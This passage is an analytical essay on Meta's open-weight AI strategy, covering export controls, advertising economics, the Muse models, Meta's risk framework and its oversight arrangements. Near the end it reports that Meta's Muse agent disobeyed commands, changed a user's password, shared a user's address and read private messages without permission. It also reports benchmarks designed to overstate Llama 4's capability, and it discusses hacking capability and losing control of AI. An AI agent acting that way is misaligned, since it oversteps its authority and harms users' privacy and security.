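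Muse Spark Open is closer to the second case. Publishing it gave China little, because several stronger Chinese models were available. Just Security made a similar argument about ChatBIT, saying that China already had capable models and that the Llama model behind ChatBIT was very old by AI standards. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that anyone could shut China out of AI advances, because American and Chinese scientists collaborate so much. In 2023 his centre counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI.

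This is a good defence of releases that trail China's best, but Meta wants American open models to be the best in the world. The closer it comes to that, the more Chinese developers will gain from each release. Openness could still favour the United States if American companies are better at turning a shared model into products and discoveries. Meta has given examples of American companies that use its models, but has not compared their gains with those of Chinese companies.

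### Chips and Chinese models

Zuckerberg doesn't think the United States should share everything. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories. Customs officers can stop chips much more easily than files, so this position fits his approach to biological weapons, where he would control physical materials because that is easier than controlling knowledge.

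However, publishing weights partly undermines those controls. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Meta. One Nvidia H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 26 million hours to do that. A Chinese laboratory that downloads the model gets the result without buying any H100s. It still needs chips to run the model for many users and to train a better one, so the controls keep much of their effect.

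Anthropic argues that distillation also weakens the controls. It says that people see Chinese models improving quickly and conclude that the controls have failed, when much of the progress came from American models. It adds that distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips, which is a reason to keep restricting them. Zuckerberg supports the controls, but his principle that anyone may learn from whatever they can observe would let Chinese laboratories do so as freely as American ones, unless he means it to apply only in the United States.

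Mark Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on Chinese open models. He argues in Meta's essay that keeping Americans from using the best open models, wherever they come from, would leave them with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer hands. A ban might have brought Meta's own models more American users, so he isn't simply seeking a protected market. Dario Amodei, who disagrees with him about much else, also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese models.

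Hugging Face's experience supports them, because in July 2026 Meta hadn't yet published any Muse weights, and a ban would have taken away the model that Hugging Face's staff relied on in an emergency. But a Chinese model might censor answers or contain faults that are hard to find in its weights. These risks could justify keeping such models out of military networks or power stations while leaving everyone else free to use them. Zuckerberg doesn't discuss this narrower restriction.

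## How the argument fits Meta's business

Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on Chinese models makes commercial sense because Meta uses far more AI than it sells, so it gains when good models get cheaper, whoever makes them. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) earned $59.4 billion from advertising, about 98% of its revenue. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that paying other companies for AI tokens had helped push up costs.

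### Why an advertising company might give models away

Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a firm that sells ink may gain by giving away printers. Language models can be a complement to advertising. Businesses use them to make advertisements and answer customers, and people use them to make the posts and videos that advertisements appear beside.

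Suppose a million small businesses each spend $100 a month on advertising. Each pays $20 for an AI model that makes the pictures and text, and $80 for space on social networks. One network then publishes a model that does the same work, and hosting companies compete until using it costs $2 a month. The company that sold the old model loses $20 million a month in revenue, and the businesses save $18 million. If they spend half their savings on more advertising, and half of that goes to the network that published the model, the network gains $4.5 million a month in revenue.

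The network needed the model for its own apps anyway, so publishing it cost almost nothing extra, but the network gave up the chance to sell access. Publishing was the right choice if selling access would have made $1 million a month, but not if it would have made $10 million. A company that only sells models would get no advertising revenue from giving away its best model, and would mainly lose customers.

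In April 2023, an analyst asked Zuckerberg about generative AI. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he expected AI to make Meta's apps more engaging, which would create more opportunities to show advertisements. He also thought tens of millions of small businesses that couldn't afford staff to chat with customers would use AI agents instead.

Neither benefit requires Meta to publish weights, however. By July 2026 more than nine million small businesses were making advertisements with Meta's AI tools, which would work just as well if Meta kept the models behind them secret. Other companies' open models also lower prices, so Meta would get some of the benefit of cheap models even if it published none of its own.

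### What Meta told investors

On the same call, Zuckerberg explained why Meta's incentives differed from those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud computing and try to keep their infrastructure software proprietary. Meta was "not selling a cloud computing service", so it did better if the whole industry used and improved the same tools.

His examples included the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the data-centre designs that he later said had saved it billions of dollars. When it released Llama 2 that July, Meta (2023) made a similar comparison with PyTorch, its free software for building AI models. It said that open-sourcing such work let the industry, "including us", benefit from other people's innovations.

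Meta (2024) gave a fuller explanation in February 2024, when Zuckerberg told investors what the company gained:

- Outsiders' feedback and work make open software safer and cheaper to run.
- Open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to add new inventions to its products.
- Developers and researchers like working on open systems that many people will use, so openness helps Meta hire them.

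Savings from outsiders' improvements could have paid for Llama. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the computation to train the largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost about $80 million. If Meta spent $1 billion a year running language models and an outsider found a way to do it 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $100 million in the first year. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they illustrate how a company that runs models on a huge scale can profit from giving one away.

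The hiring benefit is harder to judge. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that makes the Muse models, recruited heavily in its first year without publishing a language model's weights. Li told investors that hiring people with AI skills had raised Meta's compensation costs. Researchers may still prefer open work, but Meta found it could attract them in other ways.

Zuckerberg also told investors in 2024 that Meta lost little by releasing its models openly, partly because "there will be other open source models available anyway". But those other models also reduce what Meta gains. If developers can already download something as good, another free model will do little to lower prices, and developers will have less reason to standardize on Meta's tools.

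Zuckerberg described the policy as publishing general infrastructure while "keeping our specific product implementations proprietary". Llama counted as infrastructure, and the apps and their data were the product. Asked whether Meta would sell businesses API access to its models, he said he saw them more as a "back-end infrastructure advantage", The Stack reported. The policy doesn't commit Meta to publishing every model. If Meta starts selling a model, that model becomes a product, and the policy gives Meta a reason to keep it closed.

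### The grievance against Apple

Zuckerberg gave a more personal reason in his July 2024 letter. Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* that he called his experience with Apple a "major reason" for his belief in open AI. He complained about Apple's fees (the standard rate is 30% of app sales), its "arbitrary rules" and the new features it blocked.

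Apple had also damaged Meta's advertising business. In 2021 it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta uses such data to choose ads. Two years later, Li said Meta was still working to reduce the effects.

The grievance explains why Meta builds its own models instead of relying on a competitor's, but not why it publishes them, since a closed model of its own would make Meta just as independent. Zuckerberg also argued that publishing a model would lead other companies to make tools and chips for it. That reason was much more persuasive when Meta had no other way to catch up than it would be once Meta could build a competitive model privately.

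Meta is also trying to stop depending on Apple by making its own devices. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that glasses are the ideal way to use AI, and Meta's latest glasses came with Muse Spark. Selling glasses with an assistant that runs on its own servers would put Meta in Apple's position, with outside developers depending on its rules.

### From infrastructure to product

Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That was probably true, but Meta also made money from Llama. Filings in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case that authors brought against the company, disclosed that Meta received a share of the revenue of companies that hosted Llama, along with internal forecasts of revenue from generative AI. The press also reported that Meta had asked cloud companies to help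 pay for Llama.

Sharing revenue with hosts is compatible with publishing weights, because Meta earns more when more companies rent out a model. But it also gives Meta a stake in how people use the model, since Meta earns money when a customer rents Llama from one of these hosts but not when a hospital runs it in its own building. Meta therefore has an incentive to let most people use its models for free while charging large hosts, and the licence of Muse Spark Open allows this.

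In 2025, when Meta was launching a paid API for Llama, Zuckerberg was still playing down selling access directly. He said it was "not necessarily a business that we're trying to build" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*.

By July 2026 Zuckerberg was telling investors that selling to businesses was a large opportunity. This included the new Meta Model API, productivity tools, agents that deal with companies' customers, and possibly direct sales of computing power. Meta had received many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid. But Zuckerberg expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence", meaning selling the use of models that run on Meta's computers.

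Publishing a model's weights tends to destroy the profit margin on selling access to it. Suppose it costs $0.40 in computing power to produce a million tokens, and Meta can charge $2 because nobody else has the model. Once Meta publishes the weights, competition among hosts pushes the price down towards $0.40. Meta could still make money from running the model on its computers, but much less from having built it. A licence that restricts hosting would protect some of the margin.

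Two things weaken this incentive to keep models closed. Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and Meta loses nothing when a customer it lacked the computing capacity to serve uses a published model instead. The new business is also tiny compared with advertising. Non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps reached $1 billion in a quarter for the first time that spring, less than 2% of the total, and most of its growth came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Keeping models closed would therefore mainly protect sales that Meta hopes to make in the future.

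### The growing bill

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and their computers, has risen much faster than that revenue. The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026). The 2026 estimate adds the company's forecast for the last quarter to the nine-month total in ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

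| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | $39.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | $72.2 billion | 36% |
| 2026, expected | $255–258 billion | $135–145 billion | 52–57% |

The effect is clearest in free cash flow, the money left from running the business after capital spending. It fell from $11.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta (2026) reported minus $2.1 billion for the third quarter. Meta's debt rose from $18.4 billion at the end of 2023 to $83.7 billion by mid-2026.

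Language models account for only part of Meta's capital spending, because the same data centres run the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see. The computation for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost an estimated $80 million, about 0.2% of Meta's capital spending in 2024, so shareholders had little reason to object to giving the model away.

Once Meta has trained a model, the training cost shouldn't affect whether it publishes the model, because the money is already spent. Meta only has to compare what it would gain from publishing with what it would earn from selling access. But the cost matters a great deal when Meta decides whether to train the next model. A company about to spend billions of dollars has to expect a return from somewhere, and paying customers are an obvious source.

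Investors have pressed Meta to justify its AI spending. Its shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg announced even higher spending for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later, quarterly capital spending had nearly doubled, and Gerut (2026) wrote in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that AI spending and legal settlements were squeezing profit. This time, however, the shares rose almost 6% in after-hours trading, ABC Color reported.

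Li explained the October 2026 results by saying that AI was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue, through better recommendations and more time spent in the apps. If that continues, Meta can pay for its models without selling them, as Zuckerberg said in 2024. Meta can therefore keep its models open despite the spending, but the spending makes publishing a valuable one harder to justify to shareholders.

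### The charge of self-interest

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that people need open AI but doesn't trust Meta to provide it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones. He wants support for open AI "beyond these corporate interests" and as much competition as possible.

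Lane exaggerates when he says that only Meta would benefit, since hosting companies, startups and researchers have also benefited from Llama. But he is right to worry about depending on one supplier. Competition among several open developers would protect users better than any promise from Zuckerberg.

Others have pointed out that openness suits a company that is behind. Such a company has fewer customers to lose by publishing its model than the company with the best model does. The Daily Upside's *Zuck Wants to Hand AI Power to the People* argued in August 2026 that openness made more business sense for Meta than for its rivals, noting that Meta trailed Anthropic at coding and writing. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors, and win over users and the government with a political argument.

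Zuckerberg's requests to the government also closely match Meta's interests. He wants looser rules on training data, freedom to distil other companies' models, and no delays to American releases. According to PPC Land, the export controls he supports hold back foreign competitors without affecting Meta's own chip supply. But Meta's business doesn't fully fit his patriotic argument, because Chinese companies are important customers. In 2023, Meta got 10% of its revenue from advertisers based in China, most of whom were trying to reach people elsewhere.

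None of this makes his arguments false, just as selling closed models doesn't make Anthropic's warnings wrong. Self-interest is a reason to check the evidence instead of taking the speaker's word. It also helps predict how long a company will keep to a policy, since one that gives models away because this helps its business will probably stop when it no longer helps.

The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that he can ignore short-term profit. He controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't make him close a model. From January 2027, Meta will also have a class of nonvoting shares, which it could issue without weakening his control. He has spent years losing money on virtual reality and smart glasses, and Meta expects the division that makes them to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Publishing models could be another expensive project that he believes in. But he also presents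 the glasses as a future source of profit, so his willingness to lose money on them shows patience more than indifference to profit.

### What each explanation predicts

If Meta publishes models mainly because it believes that open-source AI spreads power and makes people safer, its policy shouldn't depend on whether it is ahead of its rivals or has customers for a model, though it might still withhold a dangerous one. If its reasons are mainly commercial, its policy should change as the value of selling access to its models changes.

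| Situation | Mainly commercial reasons | Mainly principled reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's best model trails those of its rivals | Publish it to attract developers | Publish it |
| Meta's best model could earn a lot from customers | Keep it closed, and publish smaller or older ones | Publish it, unless it is too dangerous |
| Other companies could make money by hosting it | Restrict them or charge them | Let anyone host it |
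| It fails a safety test | Withhold it if the harm could lead to lawsuits or new laws | Withhold it and say which test it failed |
| A rival publishes something better | Publish Meta's model, since few would pay for it | Publish it, unless it is too dangerous |

Llama 3.1's release is weak evidence for either explanation because it fits both. Meta was not in the business of selling models, it was trying to catch up, and even Mowshowitz thought the model was safe. Publishing a small model while keeping a larger one for sale fits the commercial explanation, although a developer worried about safety might do the same.

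The safety and commercial explanations for withholding a model are hard to separate because the most capable model is often both the most dangerous and the most valuable. A company that withholds it can honestly give safety as a reason and also profit from the decision. If Meta published its safety criteria in advance, outsiders could see whether it ever withheld a model that met them. Meta would give stronger evidence of principle by publishing the weights of its best model, under a licence that let anyone host it, while customers were paying well to use it.

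## Meta's closed models and its return to releasing weights

According to Nolan, Zuckerberg said in a 2024 podcast interview that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make open-sourcing it unsafe. He set no such condition in the letter he published that July. But Meta later wrote a Frontier AI Framework, where it promised to follow a table of safety measures when developing its most advanced models. So the company had prepared to withhold some weights on safety grounds before it closed its flagship model in April 2026. It is harder to tell whether it closed that model for safety reasons, because its commercial position had also changed.

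### Llama 4 and the July 2025 letter

Meta faced heavy criticism after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Outside researchers found that Meta had designed its benchmarks to make the models look more capable than they were, according to *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined “superintelligence”*. Zuckerberg was reportedly upset that people thought he was hiding a poor result.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) argued in *Meta Superintelligence* that Meta finally became alarmed when DeepSeek overtook it in open-weight models. They also examined what went wrong with Behemoth, a very large Llama 4 model that Meta never released. A developer may withhold a model because it isn't good enough, so the fact that Meta didn't release Behemoth isn't evidence that it was cautious about open weights.

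Meta responded by rebuilding its AI division. In June 2025 it invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and hired the company's co-founder Alexandr Wang to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, Expansión reported.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published his letter on "personal superintelligence" through Meta. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about what it open-sourced. He didn't name the dangers or say what a model would have to do for Meta to withhold it. He described the self-improvement Meta had seen in its AI systems as "slow for now", so his warning was about future models.

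In the letter, Zuckerberg also promised to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible". He could keep this promise without publishing any weights, since Meta can give people accounts on a hosted service. Nolan noted a commercial argument for caution as well, because rivals can copy a powerful model once it is public.

Meta didn't abandon Llama immediately. In August 2025 a team called TBD Lab was working on a new version that some employees called Llama 4.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*. Meta never released that version. The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026* reported that by December Meta was planning a language model codenamed Avocado for the first half of 2026, and that Wang had told employees it should excel at programming.

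### Muse Spark

The language model Meta released in that period was Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* called the release a pivot away from open weights and reported that the model did well on some tests of health questions and image understanding but fell short in coding and in tasks where a model must act on its own. The Financial Times' *Meta releases first AI model since Zuckerberg's spending spree* reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) called the model "the first step on our scaling ladder", so the company was already planning stronger ones.

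Meta didn't claim that Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which came out the same day, reported strong safeguards in every category measured and said the model wasn't autonomous enough to be difficult to control. But some of the protections, including extra filters in Meta's products and automated monitoring of live traffic for unexpected problems, worked only on a hosted model. The results therefore don't show that the weights would have been safe on somebody else's computer.

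### Two open models and a stronger closed one

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Mint described as the company's top-of-the-line model. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had mixed open and proprietary releases over the previous year, though none of the open ones was a successor to Llama. Meta was also preparing a stronger model, known internally as Watermelon. Zuckerberg didn't say whether it would be open or closed, according to The New York Times' *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*.

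Meta released the promised weights about nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. In the meantime, it had given the model extra safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta employees, says the training should make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

That covers a person who downloads the model and runs it unchanged. But the same post includes instructions for developers on fine-tuning the model with a program called TorchTitan, so Meta expects people to change it.

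Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, the newer hosted version. A base model is the result of the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Meta therefore published a model fairly close to its current Spark model, but not close to its best one.

Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full without publishing their weights. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability and Wonder scored 52. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat Wonder Full, with 58, so Meta had a model near the top of the field after years of trying to catch up. Muse Spark Open scored 39.

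### How Meta rates a model's risk

Meta's second framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, applies to open models, closed models and models that outsiders reach through an API. It covers three kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks, and humans losing control of an AI system. For each, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find.

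Meta then tests a version of the model without safeguards and assigns it a level of risk:

| Level | Meaning | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | It may deploy the model |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Guard the weights, and deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
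| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could make one possible that otherwise wouldn't be, with no way to reduce the risk | Guard the weights, and continue development only if the catastrophic risks are acceptable |

The framework includes a catastrophe only if nobody could currently cause it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". This baseline is stricter than the one Meta recommended to NTIA in 2024, which measured marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones as well as with older technology. Under the stricter baseline, if a Chinese open model already helps people make a weapon, that shouldn't by itself lower the rating of a Meta model that does the same. It also avoids the problem of risk building up over many releases that each add only a little.

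It is hard to see how Meta could publish a model rated High under the rule about guarding weights, because it would have to protect the weights from theft and then give them to everyone. This would make sense only if Meta first changed the weights so that the model stayed at moderate risk even after people altered it, and researchers haven't found a reliable way to do this.

In October 2026 Meta began referring to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but its assessment of Wonder still used the levels "high" and "moderate or lower". According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that Wonder posed a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier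 »* reported that the safeguards included special safety training and classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous material.

Such a rating doesn't apply to published weights. Suppose Wonder's training makes it refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and the classifiers stop 95% of the rest. Then one dangerous request in 200 succeeds. If someone runs the weights without the classifiers, one in ten succeeds, and if they also train away the refusals, nearly all do.

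Wonder Full also seems to be much better at hacking than Llama 3.1. In a test called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden "flag". Clubic reported that Wonder Full obtained 92 flags, but used the flaw the test's designers expected in only 21 cases. A model that finds unexpected exploits is useful to both defenders and attackers, and its behavior is harder for testers to predict.

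### Three explanations for Meta's choices

Three explanations fit Meta's record since April 2026, some better than others. Meta may withhold models because they are dangerous. It may be trying to beat its competitors by selling some models and attracting developers with free ones. Or it may publish models when outsiders can use them cheaply and don't want to depend on a hosted service.

| Decision | Safety | Competition | Cost and usefulness |
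|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark closed, April | Possible, but Meta reported no serious danger | Partly: it kept the model from rivals, but Meta wasn't yet selling access | No: hosting companies could have offered it cheaply |
| Muse Glimmer published, August | Yes: it is small and much less capable | Yes: Meta could attract developers at little cost | Yes: it runs on a laptop |
| Muse Spark Open published, October | Yes: Meta added safety training first | Yes: Meta had a stronger model to sell | Partly: few people can run it themselves, but hosts can |
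| Muse Wonder closed, October | Yes: Meta couldn't rule out high risk without safeguards | Yes: it can compete with the best paid models | No: many businesses would want their own copy |
| Muse Ember closed, November | No: Meta had already published a more capable model | Partly: Meta sells access, but at very low prices | No: a small model is the easiest kind to run privately |

The safety explanation fits Wonder best. Meta's own tests gave it a reason to keep the weights private, although *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the safeguards without giving them as the reason the model is closed. Safety also explains some of the delay before Muse Spark Open. It is a weaker explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed in April, since Meta didn't say that publishing the model would be dangerous.

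Competition can explain both why Meta closes models and why it opens them, so this explanation would fit almost any decision Meta made. GDN Online noted that Chinese startups were leading in open-weight models in August 2026, which gave Meta a reason to release a model that would win back developers. Meta also had a reason to keep its best model for paying customers. Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Free Press Journal. Wonder Full is available only with a subscription to Muse Code, reportedly for $50 or $200 a month.

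A more specific commercial explanation is that Meta publishes models that trail competitors and sells the ones that lead. Its October decisions fit this explanation well, because Muse Spark Open was behind the best Chinese open models and Wonder Full was ahead of most closed ones. The decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights in April fits less well. The model trailed in coding, and Meta had no paid API until July, so it gave up developers' goodwill without earning anything directly from the model. Meta may have wanted to be able to sell the model later. Publishing the weights would also have shown rivals the design of a model family that Meta had just rebuilt from scratch.

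Muse Glimmer's usefulness and low computing needs explain why Meta chose it for its return to releasing weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* called the release well timed, because many businesses want to run models locally for privacy and control over their data, and small local models save computing power. But those businesses would also like a copy of Wonder, so their needs can't explain why Meta withheld it.

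Either safety concerns or a wish to protect sales could explain why Meta keeps Wonder closed. Safety is an unlikely reason for keeping Muse Ember closed, because this small model, launched in November 2026, is less capable than Muse Spark Open, which Meta had already judged safe to publish. Meta may still publish Ember later, as it did with Spark 1.2, and at Ember's prices little revenue depends on the choice. Ember is therefore only modest evidence that Meta doesn't publish every model it considers safe.

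### Keeping powerful models for themselves

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", however much they justified it on grounds of safety. Meta isn't doing this with Wonder, because developers can pay for hosted access, which spreads the model's abilities while Meta keeps control of it. A company can use Wonder today to look for flaws in its own software, for example.

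Zuckerberg's warning is about models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, and outsiders know little about them. Under its April framework, Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. It promises to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate", but not to publish one. Meta also states in the framework that the probability of humans losing control of a model is similar whether the model is open, closed or used only inside the company. This supports Zuckerberg's view that keeping a model private doesn't make it safe.

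But the framework could also lead Meta to do what Zuckerberg warns against. If Meta builds a high-risk model and can't find adequate safeguards, the rule for that risk level forbids deploying the model but doesn't require Meta to stop developing it or using it internally. Meta would then have a powerful model that nobody else could use, and would justify this on safety grounds. Zuckerberg could avoid this by deleting the model or giving trusted outsiders access, but his essay doesn't discuss the case.

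He does address one way a laboratory could benefit from a private model, by letting it improve itself. On 15 September he wrote that Meta was using most of its computing power to serve users and suggested that other laboratories could offer similar guarantees, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Outsiders would need access to Meta's records to confirm how it uses its computing power.

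### Who can stop a release

Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer (Wang) or its director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is safe to deploy. Wang's division also builds the models. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that he shouldn't be the only person deciding how Meta releases superintelligence. He said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them.

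The directors' review could prevent a careless release, but he didn't say whether they can block a model that fails it. They also have no stated role when Meta withholds a model that has passed. If Meta keeps a safe model closed to make money, the arrangement doesn't require anyone to explain why.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos have relevant experience as members of the Oversight Board, a body Meta launched in 2019 in response to several crises on its social networks. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that effective oversight needs three things:

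- overseers who can make binding decisions, control their own membership and don't fear losing their funding
- standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient
- published decisions that outsiders can criticise.

Meta's directors do badly on the first, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them. They could do better on the second if they refused to weaken the criteria when a valuable model is about to fail them. For the third, Meta promises a report on each frontier release explaining why it deployed the model, but it released both Wonder and Muse Spark Open before their full reports were ready. The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open because Meta can't recall its weights.

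Meta also signed a White House accord in September 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering making it binding. An outside auditor could check whether Meta followed its own framework, which the public can't do from the company's announcements.

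In his September post, Zuckerberg also argued that laboratories will be careful because they face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm, ETV Bharat reported. But in 2024 Meta opposed SB 1047, partly because the bill could make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. If Meta's view prevailed, legal pressure would be weakest for open weights, where the company is least able to correct a mistake.

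### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg's main example of caution was that Meta had delayed Muse for months to make it safer. Muse was the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September, not a model as some reports said, so the delay had nothing to do with publishing weights. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that Meta had a version it could have released by April. In tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites, and Meta spent months working on its safety features.

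In August a rival agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI products, knew about recent problems, including a test in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct led to the release.

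If the anonymous accounts are right, Meta was willing to wait for safety only until waiting put it at a competitive disadvantage. The consequences so far seem limited. Muse gave one user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace and read another user's private messages without permission. Meta can change a hosted agent after such failures, but it could not take back a model's weights after releasing them, so Zuckerberg's response to competition matters for Meta's open models too.

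### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if AI systems could improve themselves without limits, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought the industry would probably have to depart sharply from its "default path".

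Critics pointed out that Wang was leading one of the companies racing to build this technology. He replied the next day that this path wasn't inevitable. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he cited the delay of Muse, the White House accord and Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on users as evidence of Meta's caution. But Expansión noted that his original post didn't specify what the industry should change, so the post gives little indication of whether Meta should publish stronger models.

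Wang wrote that models no longer lack intelligence, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". People who download a model can fill these gaps by fine-tuning it on specialist data, connecting it to tools and running repeated experiments. If Wang is right, a published model may become much more capable in other people's hands than it was when Meta tested it.
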